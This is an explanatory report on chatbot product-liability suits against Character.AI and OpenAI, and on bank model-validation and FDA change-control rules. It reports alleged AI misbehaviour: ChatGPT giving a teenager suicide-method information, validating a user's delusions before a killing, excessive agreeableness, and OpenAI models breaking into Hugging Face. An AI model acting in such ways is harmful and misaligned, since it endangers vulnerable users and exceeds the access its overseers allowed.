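Lawsuits over chatbots are the most urgent cases in which American courts have had to consider whether software is a product. Since October 2024, families have sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and OpenAI over suicides, killings and mental breakdowns. Both companies changed their products over the same period. Each company develops models and runs the app people use, so no bank or software vendor stands between the injured person and the developer. If liability can change how a company trains its models, the effect should be easiest to see in these cases. No trial has tested the families' allegations.

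### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that the app had drawn him into a dependent and sexualised relationship with a chatbot. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment bars such claims against media and technology companies, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also ruled that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it.

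That distinction could steer later cases towards product-layer changes. A missing age check is clearly part of the app, but a trained tendency to agree with users is harder to classify because it appears only in the chatbot's words. A lawyer relying on the ruling would therefore have a stronger case about the age check.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without disclosing the terms. The ruling does not bind other courts, and because of the settlement, no jury will decide which safer design the company should have used.

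### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that ChatGPT, then running on the model GPT-4o, became his confidant, drew him away from his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They claim strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn.

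The lawyers point to OpenAI's own products to show that a safer design was feasible. They allege that until May 2024 the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content, and that OpenAI then instructed it to keep such conversations going. ChatGPT still refused to reproduce copyrighted books. They also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If the family can prove this, they won't need an expert to predict how a differently trained model would have behaved.

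The changes they ask for are mostly of the same practical kind.

| What the family wants the court to order | Kind of response |
|---|---|
| Age verification, parental consent and parental controls | Product-layer change |
| Automatic end to a conversation about self-harm or suicide methods | Product-layer change |
| Reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts | Product-layer change |
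| Refusals that users cannot get around | Product-layer or training change |
| Warnings about psychological dependence | Product-layer change |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Compliance work |
| Deletion of models built from minors' conversations that OpenAI obtained without safeguards | Training change |

The last request would cost OpenAI far more than the others because the company might have to train replacement models. The lawyers make this request in the body of the complaint but leave it out of their final list of demands. They do not ask for interpretability, since they can argue the case from the chat logs and OpenAI's published guidelines.

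OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis services and trusted people, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also blamed misuse, noting that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*). Both sides therefore depend on the chat history. But the number of referrals doesn't settle whether the design was defective, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give dangerous information in the next.

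The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a judge combined it with 11 others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed, and paused all 12 until a coordinating judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re* (2026)). In August, a year after the family sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' leadership team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

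### From a few families to nine states

ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI litigation, counted 13 product-liability suits against AI companies in November 2025, after lawyers filed seven against OpenAI in one day. By October 2026, OpenAI alone faced dozens of private suits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The claims have also spread to other injuries. In one case, parents allege that ChatGPT gave their daughter a schedule for reducing her seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

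Some victims took no part in the chatbot conversations at issue, and market pressure alone does little to protect them. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued in state court, and lawyers for Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. The federal plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

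OpenAI asked the federal court to wait for the California cases. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, partly because the company may have known different things about the risk of self-harm and the risk of harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). A developer that tests only for self-harm may therefore still face claims over violence. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

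Courts can act faster when the remedy is simple. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep the account suspended and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI could obey the order without changing the model.

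In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, after its attorney general had opened a criminal investigation. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, designed it to win users' trust by agreeing with them, and improperly collected children's data. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists their demands, which include damages, civil penalties and orders to modify ChatGPT.

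These suits could cost OpenAI much more than the fines under state frontier AI laws. They follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, as Levy reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). But Meta faced 42 attorneys general in 2023, while only nine states have sued OpenAI. A company accused of misleading consumers can also partly address the claim at little cost if it stops promising that its product is safe.

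### The changes in order

The table sets the main changes beside the lawsuits and political events closest to them.

| Date | Lawsuit or political event | What the company changed | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI adds crisis messages and new limits for minors | Mostly product-layer |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | It announces a separate, more cautious model for teenagers | Training and product-layer |
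| April 2025 | None against OpenAI | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too agreeable | Reversal of a training change |
| 4 August 2025 | Press reports of delusions and dependency | OpenAI announces break reminders and better detection of distress | Product-layer and training |
| September 2025 | Raine suit, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, a Senate hearing | OpenAI launches parental controls, announces age prediction and starts routing sensitive conversations to other models | Product-layer |
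| 3 October 2025 | Raine suit pending | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress | Training |
| October–November 2025 | California passes a chatbot law; senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Product-layer |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle | OpenAI starts using age prediction in ChatGPT | Product-layer |
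| February 2026 | California court combines 12 cases | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Replacement with other models |
| May 2026 | Suits over violence pending | OpenAI trains ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up over time, and adds notes on earlier conversations | Training and product-layer |
| August 2026 | Meta's settlement | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Product-layer |

Changes to the product around the model are more common than changes to its training, as the theory predicts, but both have occurred. The Raines wanted ChatGPT to refuse or end dangerous conversations. OpenAI instead trained it to continue them more safely, by calming the user and pointing to outside help. The family's lawyers call the company's response cosmetic because it did not restore the old rule on refusals.

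Ending a conversation reliably stops the chatbot from giving dangerous information, but it may also cut off someone who is ready to accept help, so it is uncertain whether ending the conversation is safer than continuing it. If a filter that ends conversations is bad for users in distress, a company has more reason to pay for training. A bank that chooses a scorecard over an opaque model does not face this trade-off.

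### How OpenAI measured the October update

OpenAI reported its results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company and its clinical advisers wrote guidelines on good and bad responses, and OpenAI then estimated how often the new GPT-5 model's responses in real use fell short of them. Clinicians also compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's, and automated graders scored the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

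| Area | Fall in substandard responses in real use | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automated score, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The automated scores improved most. In the first row, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while clinicians found a drop of 39%. The two drops are not directly comparable because they are based on different questions and different older models. The August scores were also low partly because of how OpenAI chose the questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly. On a test of self-harm instructions that OpenAI already used,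 the score rose from 80.5% to 89%.

The clinicians' ratings are probably the best evidence of a real improvement, even though two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and disagreement alone would not easily explain improvements of 39% to 52% in all three areas.

The figures for real use are harder to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. A 65% fall could mean that substandard responses dropped from 10% to 3.5% of these conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI's figure for self-harm also combines the effects of the new model and "additional safeguards", so it can't show how much of the gain came from training.

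Even a low failure rate would affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company claimed over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so this would be about a million people a week. If 1% of them received a dangerous response, that would be about 10,000 people every week. The tests measure only what ChatGPT writes, so they can't show how many deaths or injuries the update prevented.

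In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of results in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. Safe responses in long conversations rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI again left out the starting rates, so the 50% rise could be from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

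OpenAI had begun some of this work before the Raines sued. It withdrew the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in April 2025, four months earlier, after users complained. Three weeks before the suit, it announced break reminders and published *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* links those changes to months of scrutiny and reports of users in crisis. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it was already developing better tests of how the model responded to distress, and those tests led to the October update.

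Liability could still have had an effect. Garcia had sued Character.AI ten months before the Raines sued OpenAI, and Conway had let Garcia's case proceed in May 2025. OpenAI's lawyers could see that a similar suit was likely, so a change made before *Raine* could have been a response to that risk.

The Raine suit probably affected the timing of OpenAI's changes. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so immediately. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and set out a 120-day plan, while stressing that the work was already under way. Parental controls are the change the suit is most likely to have caused, or at least hastened,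 because the family had asked for them and OpenAI delivered them about five weeks after the filing.

OpenAI's account of its motives is weak evidence. Because plaintiffs in California can cite later fixes against it, the company has a reason to describe each change as long planned. But a long-planned fix suggests that the company already knew of the problem. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and the Raines' lawyers argue that the company therefore already knew of the problem.

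Political pressure seems to explain other changes better than lawsuits do. OpenAI announced its age-prediction plan on the day of a Senate hearing on chatbots, five days after the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it and six other companies. When Character.AI decided to end open-ended chat for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators, and senators had proposed a ban the day before. Meta offers a rough comparison because it had faced no comparable lawsuit over a death when it said in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers. Its announcement followed a Reuters investigation and a senator's inquiry.

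The removal of GPT-4o is the weakest evidence that the lawsuits had an effect. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, before the Raine suit, and restored it for paying users after they protested. When it retired the model in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protests show why a company might hesitate to make a model less agreeable. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive", which had made it less enjoyable for many users, and that it would relax most of the restrictions. Edelson PC cites the post as proof that OpenAI still put engagement first.

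The lawsuits may also have influenced which harms OpenAI reported on. Its October 2025 results covered psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance. Its May 2026 results, published five months after the suits over Adams's death, also covered harm to others. The company credited years of work with experts and did not mention the suits. News coverage of the killing could also have prompted the addition.

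Liability seems to have worked together with press coverage and political pressure, and it is impossible to tell from these cases how much each contributed. Lawsuits produce much of that coverage. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified at the Senate hearing.

### Companion-chatbot laws

Legislators also made some of these changes mandatory. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. That definition probably includes ChatGPT. Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexually explicit material. From July 2027,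 operators must also report each year on their crisis referrals.

Almost all of this work is compliance or changes to the product around the model. The duty to prevent dangerous content could lead companies to train their models differently, but a filter may satisfy it. Unlike the state laws on frontier developers, SB 243 lets injured people sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A missed reminder is easy to prove, and a million violations would cost $1 billion, so companies have a strong reason to make sure such features work.

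New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis procedures and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. Legislators introduced the proposals behind both laws after *Garcia* but before *Raine*.

California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. A developer could hardly have met that standard with a reminder or a published procedure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243, warning that it might amount to a ban on children's use of such tools.

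### Gains beyond self-harm

OpenAI ran its standard safety tests on both the August version and the October update, which gives a rare chance to see whether training that followed a public controversy also improved a model in other ways. Higher scores are better in every row of this table except the last.

| Test | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids sexually exploitative content | 78.5% | 91.0% |
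| Avoids help with non-violent wrongdoing | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Avoids threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Avoids extremist content | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Resists known tricks to get help with non-violent crime | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Answers factual questions correctly | 46% | 44% |
| Invents an answer to a factual question | 49% | 52% |

The October version also handled most other kinds of harmful request better. Its resistance to known tricks improved slightly in all four categories that OpenAI tested, while its factual accuracy became slightly worse. The work on distress didn't necessarily cause any of these differences, because the October version may have included unrelated training.

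Behaviour in long conversations matters more for controllability. The Raines' lawyers point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested one message at a time, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. OpenAI later built harder tests of long conversations and reported over 95% reliability on them. Keeping to instructions over hundreds of messages is also useful in an AI agent that works for hours. OpenAI has not shown that the improvement extends to agents, and said in May 2026 only that it may explore similar methods for risks in biology and cybersecurity.

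Teen protections create a more general demand for controllable models. In *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes a setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about violence, dangerous challenges and some kinds of role-play. The setting is a change to the product around the model, but if it works by instructing the model, it needs the model to follow those instructions reliably. A developer that wants one model to serve both a 14-year-old and an adult novelist therefore has a reason to train it to be easier to steer.

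None of these tests measures whether an agent stops when told to or stays within its permissions. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face nine months after the October update. The state suits are the first of these cases to address that kind of failure directly. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states raise concerns about rogue agents and cite OpenAI's own statements about the break-in, and that Iowa makes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

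Such an order would create more direct demand for controllability than any other remedy in these cases, but it is also the hardest to win. A judge can check whether ChatGPT has parental controls, but researchers have no agreed test for alignment, so the judge would have to decide what counts as proof of it. The states have a stronger claim under consumer-protection law over promises that OpenAI allegedly broke, such as its pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

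## Validation and change rules in banking and medicine

Bank and medical-device regulators have more experience than courts in checking whether a model works. Bank regulators have long expected banks to carry out *model validation*, an independent check that a model is sound and fit for its stated use. Device makers must follow *change control*, a set of rules for which changes to an approved product need a new review. Both practices work only if a model stays the same long enough for someone to check it, but frontier developers often replace their models and retire the old ones. Either developers must keep models available and let customers examine them, or regulators must relax their rules.

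### What banks had to show under SR 11-7

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models, known as SR 11-7. The guidance was not law, but examiners could criticise a bank that fell short of it. Banks were expected to have models challenged by people who had not built them and who had enough standing in the bank to force changes.

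Suppose the bank in the lending example uses a scorecard to predict which borrowers will default. Its reviewers would have had three main jobs:

1. *Conceptual soundness.* They ask why the scorecard uses these factors, what data produced the points, and which assumptions could fail.
2. *Outcomes analysis.* They compare predictions with events. If the scorecard predicts that 4% of 5,000 borrowers will default, they expect about 200 defaults. Chance alone would rarely add more than 30, so 290 defaults would mean that something is wrong.
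3. *Ongoing monitoring.* They check whether the scorecard still works as customers, products and the economy change, and review it at least once a year.

A material change to a model meant validating it again. The same principles applied to models that a bank bought. The bank was supposed to ask the vendor for test results and evidence of how the model was built, and to plan for when the vendor stopped supporting it.

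Frontier models fit these rules badly. The bank doesn't have the training data, and nobody can fully explain why the weights produce a particular recommendation. Outcomes analysis is also slow, since a lender needs a year or more of repayments to learn whether its decisions were good. By then the developer may have announced the model's retirement. If examiners had applied SR 11-7 strictly to frontier models, banks would have had a reason to pay for interpretability, documentation and version pinning, but also a reason to keep using scorecards.

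### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 keeps the three parts of validation but makes them more flexible. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), SR 26-2 replaces detailed expectations for boards, annual policy reviews and internal audits with general principles. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the agency also withdrew its model risk handbook for examiners and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

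The new guidance says "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the regulators' power to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore still object to a badly run model, but has to show more than a departure from the guidance.

Another footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's own risk management should determine what controls these systems need. In the lending example, the guidance probably covers the scorecard that makes the decision but not the frontier model that extracts figures from payslips. If the frontier model reads irregular income as no income, even a properly validated scorecard will refuse good applicants. Outcomes analysis won't easily reveal the mistake,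 because the bank can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

SR 26-2 creates little firm demand for interpretability, even for the machine-learning models it covers. Where reviewers can't usefully examine a model's theory, the Federal Reserve suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models", so a bank can choose benchmarking instead. The Federal Reserve also accepts that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, though it still expects the bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new approach to vendor models as streamlined.

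Generative AI can reasonably be left out of the guidance, because SR 11-7 concerned models that turn data into numerical estimates, and a model that writes emails or makes payments can fail in other ways. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) sees limits in both the old and the new guidance for this reason. But the poor fit is also a reason to write better rules. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many of the questions about AI agents themselves.

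### What examiners ask in the meantime

The agencies said in April that they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but there was no public sign of it by early December. Meanwhile, AI had become a subject of routine examinations by June, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received a list of possible questions, documents and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September.

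Regulators were asking more pointed questions by October. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other top American regulators were asking whether banks use Chinese technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack.

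The question about control comes closest to what safety researchers want, but a bank can answer much of it with a list of its agents, limits on what each may access, and a way to switch them off. The question about Chinese technology may affect which developer a bank buys from, but it doesn't give any developer a reason to train a model differently.

On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call AI, following an executive order. The framework has 16 components, including testing, vendor risk, human oversight and auditability. Its main principle is that controls should depend on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. The OCC notes that a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps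 staff draft documents.

The OCC's framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. It lets them adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to models that come from third parties or change continuously. Under SR 11-7, a material change was a reason to repeat validation, while the new framework also treats frequent change as a reason to alter how validation is done.

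Bank examiners' findings are confidential, so examiners might press banks harder in private, and public documents may understate the demand. But recent policies also make it harder for examiners to issue criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to drop these policies because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

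### Change plans for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more direct power over changes to products, because many medical devices cannot go on sale in the United States without its permission. Under its common 510(k) route, a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker must apply again if it makes a major change to the device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

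That rule is awkward for software that improves with new data. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker get certain changes approved in advance. The plan describes each change, explains how the maker will make and test it, and assesses its likely effects. If a later change follows the plan, the maker doesn't have to notify the FDA again. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes a similar exception in the EU, where changes that a provider defined in advance don't require a new assessment.

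The maker of Fibresolve, AI software that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, used such a plan to retrain its model. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The maker had to ensure that no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and check that the update was no worse for particular groups of patients. A regulator's rule therefore shaped how a company trained a model. But the company could accept conditions on training because it was retraining a specialised model for its own device, whereas a customer of a frontier developer does not control how the model is trained.

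Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that public records listed the permitted changes for 90% of the plans, described how the manufacturer would make them for 83%, and for 72% covered all four elements that the researchers looked for.

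The researchers call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that unidentified barriers remain. The figure suggests that, for most devices, the maker didn't think being able to make changes quickly was worth the work of getting permission in advance. It doesn't show that the makers of the other 751 devices avoided updating them, since some changes never needed a new application and some devices may not have needed changing.

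### A language model that doesn't choose the dose

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing large language model. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan the patient's doctor has set.

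The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* compares UpDoc with an older insulin product, d-Nav, and never mentions a language model. It requires any planned change to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Data from other sources must match what the patient would have entered by hand, with no errors allowed. The hypothetical insulin app in the discussion of product liability is the opposite, because a frontier model recommends the dose.

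It is unclear whether UpDoc counts as a first. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. That statement might be compatible with UpDoc's clearance if the FDA regards the dosing software as the device and the chat as a way to enter data. Either way, UpDoc got its clearance by keeping the language model away from the decision that could do the most harm, as the bank does by using a scorecard to decide on loans.

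### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

That solution won't work for a device that has to interpret symptoms or advise a patient in its own words. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate such devices, listing 26 questions in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The document isn't draft guidance, and it doesn't settle whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the document discusses.

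The paper proposes judging risk on a grid, with the software's independence on one axis and the harm a wrong output could cause on the other. Independence is lowest when the software gives general information, and increases as it tells someone what to do, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but telling a patient how to adjust basal insulin is high risk, even though the software only provides information. When the software acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

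A maker can't lower its score by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. Software for patients may score higher than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

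The paper compares approving a device to licensing a doctor, who passes exams and then works under supervision. The exam would cover up to ten elements, depending on the device. The last column of this table is a judgment about how far a device maker could fix a failure without a better model.

| Element | What the tests would look for | What the device maker could do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Spots danger in time without sending everyone to hospital | Often enough: fixed rules for danger signs |
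| Staying within scope | Resists tricks, emotional pressure and gradual drift; doesn't refuse proper requests | Some: filters |
| Uncertainty | Avoids false confidence on disputed or outdated questions | Some: refer certain topics to a clinician |
| Clinical knowledge | Knows current guidelines and drug interactions | A lot: supply approved texts |
| Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions; doesn't settle on a diagnosis too early | Some: a fixed questionnaire |
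| Calculation | Gets doses and unit conversions right | Nearly everything: ordinary software |
| Communication | Uses plain, kind and non-coercive language | Some: instructions to the model |
| Robustness | Gives consistent answers despite rewording, reordering or long conversations | Little |
| Different groups | Works across dialects, accents and levels of literacy | Little, unless it can train the model further |
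| Acting as an agent | Plans safely, notices tool errors and asks before irreversible steps | Some: approval steps |

These tests are much more specific than the AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" robustness. A device maker could run the robustness test on several frontier models and buy the one that does best, which would reward developers for better training. Innolitics reads the paper as open to shared benchmarks that would let reviewers compare devices. If many makers had to pass the same benchmark, a developer could profit from training a model to do well on it.

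The FDA would test the finished device, however, "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies adapt. A maker could therefore pass with a mediocre model surrounded by good filters. Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the new exam mostly renames verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz also notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a maker should set the requirements that determine its pass marks. Without that guidance, two makers could set very different standards for the same task.

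The paper's most consequential idea may be to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this. It argues that a pre-launch study tests one version on one population, can bankrupt a small company, and misses failures that appear only in use. Lenz replies that the FDA has offered similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them in practice. If the FDA goes ahead this time, makers will spend less on proving that a model works and more on software that monitors it.

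### When the developer changes the model

A device can also change without any action by its maker, when a frontier developer updates the model it relies on. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the FDA asks, in Question 24 of the paper, how makers should detect such updates and evaluate their effects. The options for controlling changes range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA permission before the change takes effect.

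Innolitics suggested in 2024 that device makers repeat a performance test every night. Suppose a device handles 98% of 500 new test conversations correctly, failing about 10 a night. If an unannounced update reduces its accuracy to 95%, failures will rise to about 25, and the maker will probably notice the next morning. But if the update makes a rare and dangerous error five times as common, raising it from one conversation in 10,000 to one in 2,000, the test won't contain a single example on almost four nights out of five. The maker therefore needs the developer to announce updates so that it knows when to look for rare errors.

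The FDA's proposed solution is a voluntary "master file", in which a developer would confidentially describe its model to the agency. With the developer's permission, device makers could then rely on the file without seeing it. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that the FDA already does something similar for drugs, where the supplier of a gel capsule can keep its recipe from the drug company. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the source of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups, whether it provides audit logs, and what its developer promises about updates.

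The FDA doubts that developers will take part. In its next question, it refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Having a file wouldn't mean a model was approved for any medical use, and the device maker would stay responsible for the finished product. A developer would gain only if the file attracted customers. Innolitics thinks it could, because device makers would prefer a model that is easier to get through FDA review.

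Disclosure should take little work, because the developer already has most of the information and one file could serve every device maker. The promise about updates is a greater burden, because a developer that commits to 12 months' notice of changes must keep old models running or delay improvements for everyone who uses that version. A developer might therefore file the description but leave the promise vague, although device makers need the promise at least as much.

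### A cleared device whose model is retired

Suppose a small company sells a diabetes app designed like UpDoc. A frontier model holds the conversation, and fixed software calculates the dose. The developer announces that it will retire the model in 60 days. The company has to work through several questions:

1. *Does its change plan cover a new model?* UpDoc's published plan allows changes to default values, insulin products, dosing features, the interface and methods of entering data. Replacing the language model isn't on the list. If the company's plan is similar, it can't safely rely on it.
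2. *Is the new model as safe?* The company replays 2,000 recorded conversations in which patients mention symptoms of low blood sugar. The old model missed the symptoms in 4 of them and the new one misses 9. Chance could easily explain a difference this small, so the company needs a larger test.
3. *Could the change significantly affect safety?* If the larger test shows no important difference, the company can record its reasons and switch. Because the model doesn't calculate the dose, it has a reasonable argument. An app whose model chose the dose would have a much weaker one.
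4. *What happens if the FDA must review the change?* Suppose testing takes 42 days and preparing the application takes 28. The FDA aims to decide most such applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. The total is 160 days, so the old model disappears 100 days too early.

The company could ask patients to type in their readings during those 100 days, as UpDoc already allows. If losing the conversation feature cost $10,000 a day, the company would pay the developer up to $1 million just for server time to keep the old model running.

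The 60 days come from Anthropic's published policy in 2025, which promised at least that much notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave about three months' notice when it withdrew a preview version of GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025. Even with that much notice, the company would be about 70 days short. Both developers have sold dated versions of their models, so customers can avoid a silent upgrade while a version remains available. Anthropic also promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as it exists, but a device maker can't use a preserved model unless the developer keeps serving it. Developers may have changed these terms since, and a large bank or device maker may be able to negotiate better ones.

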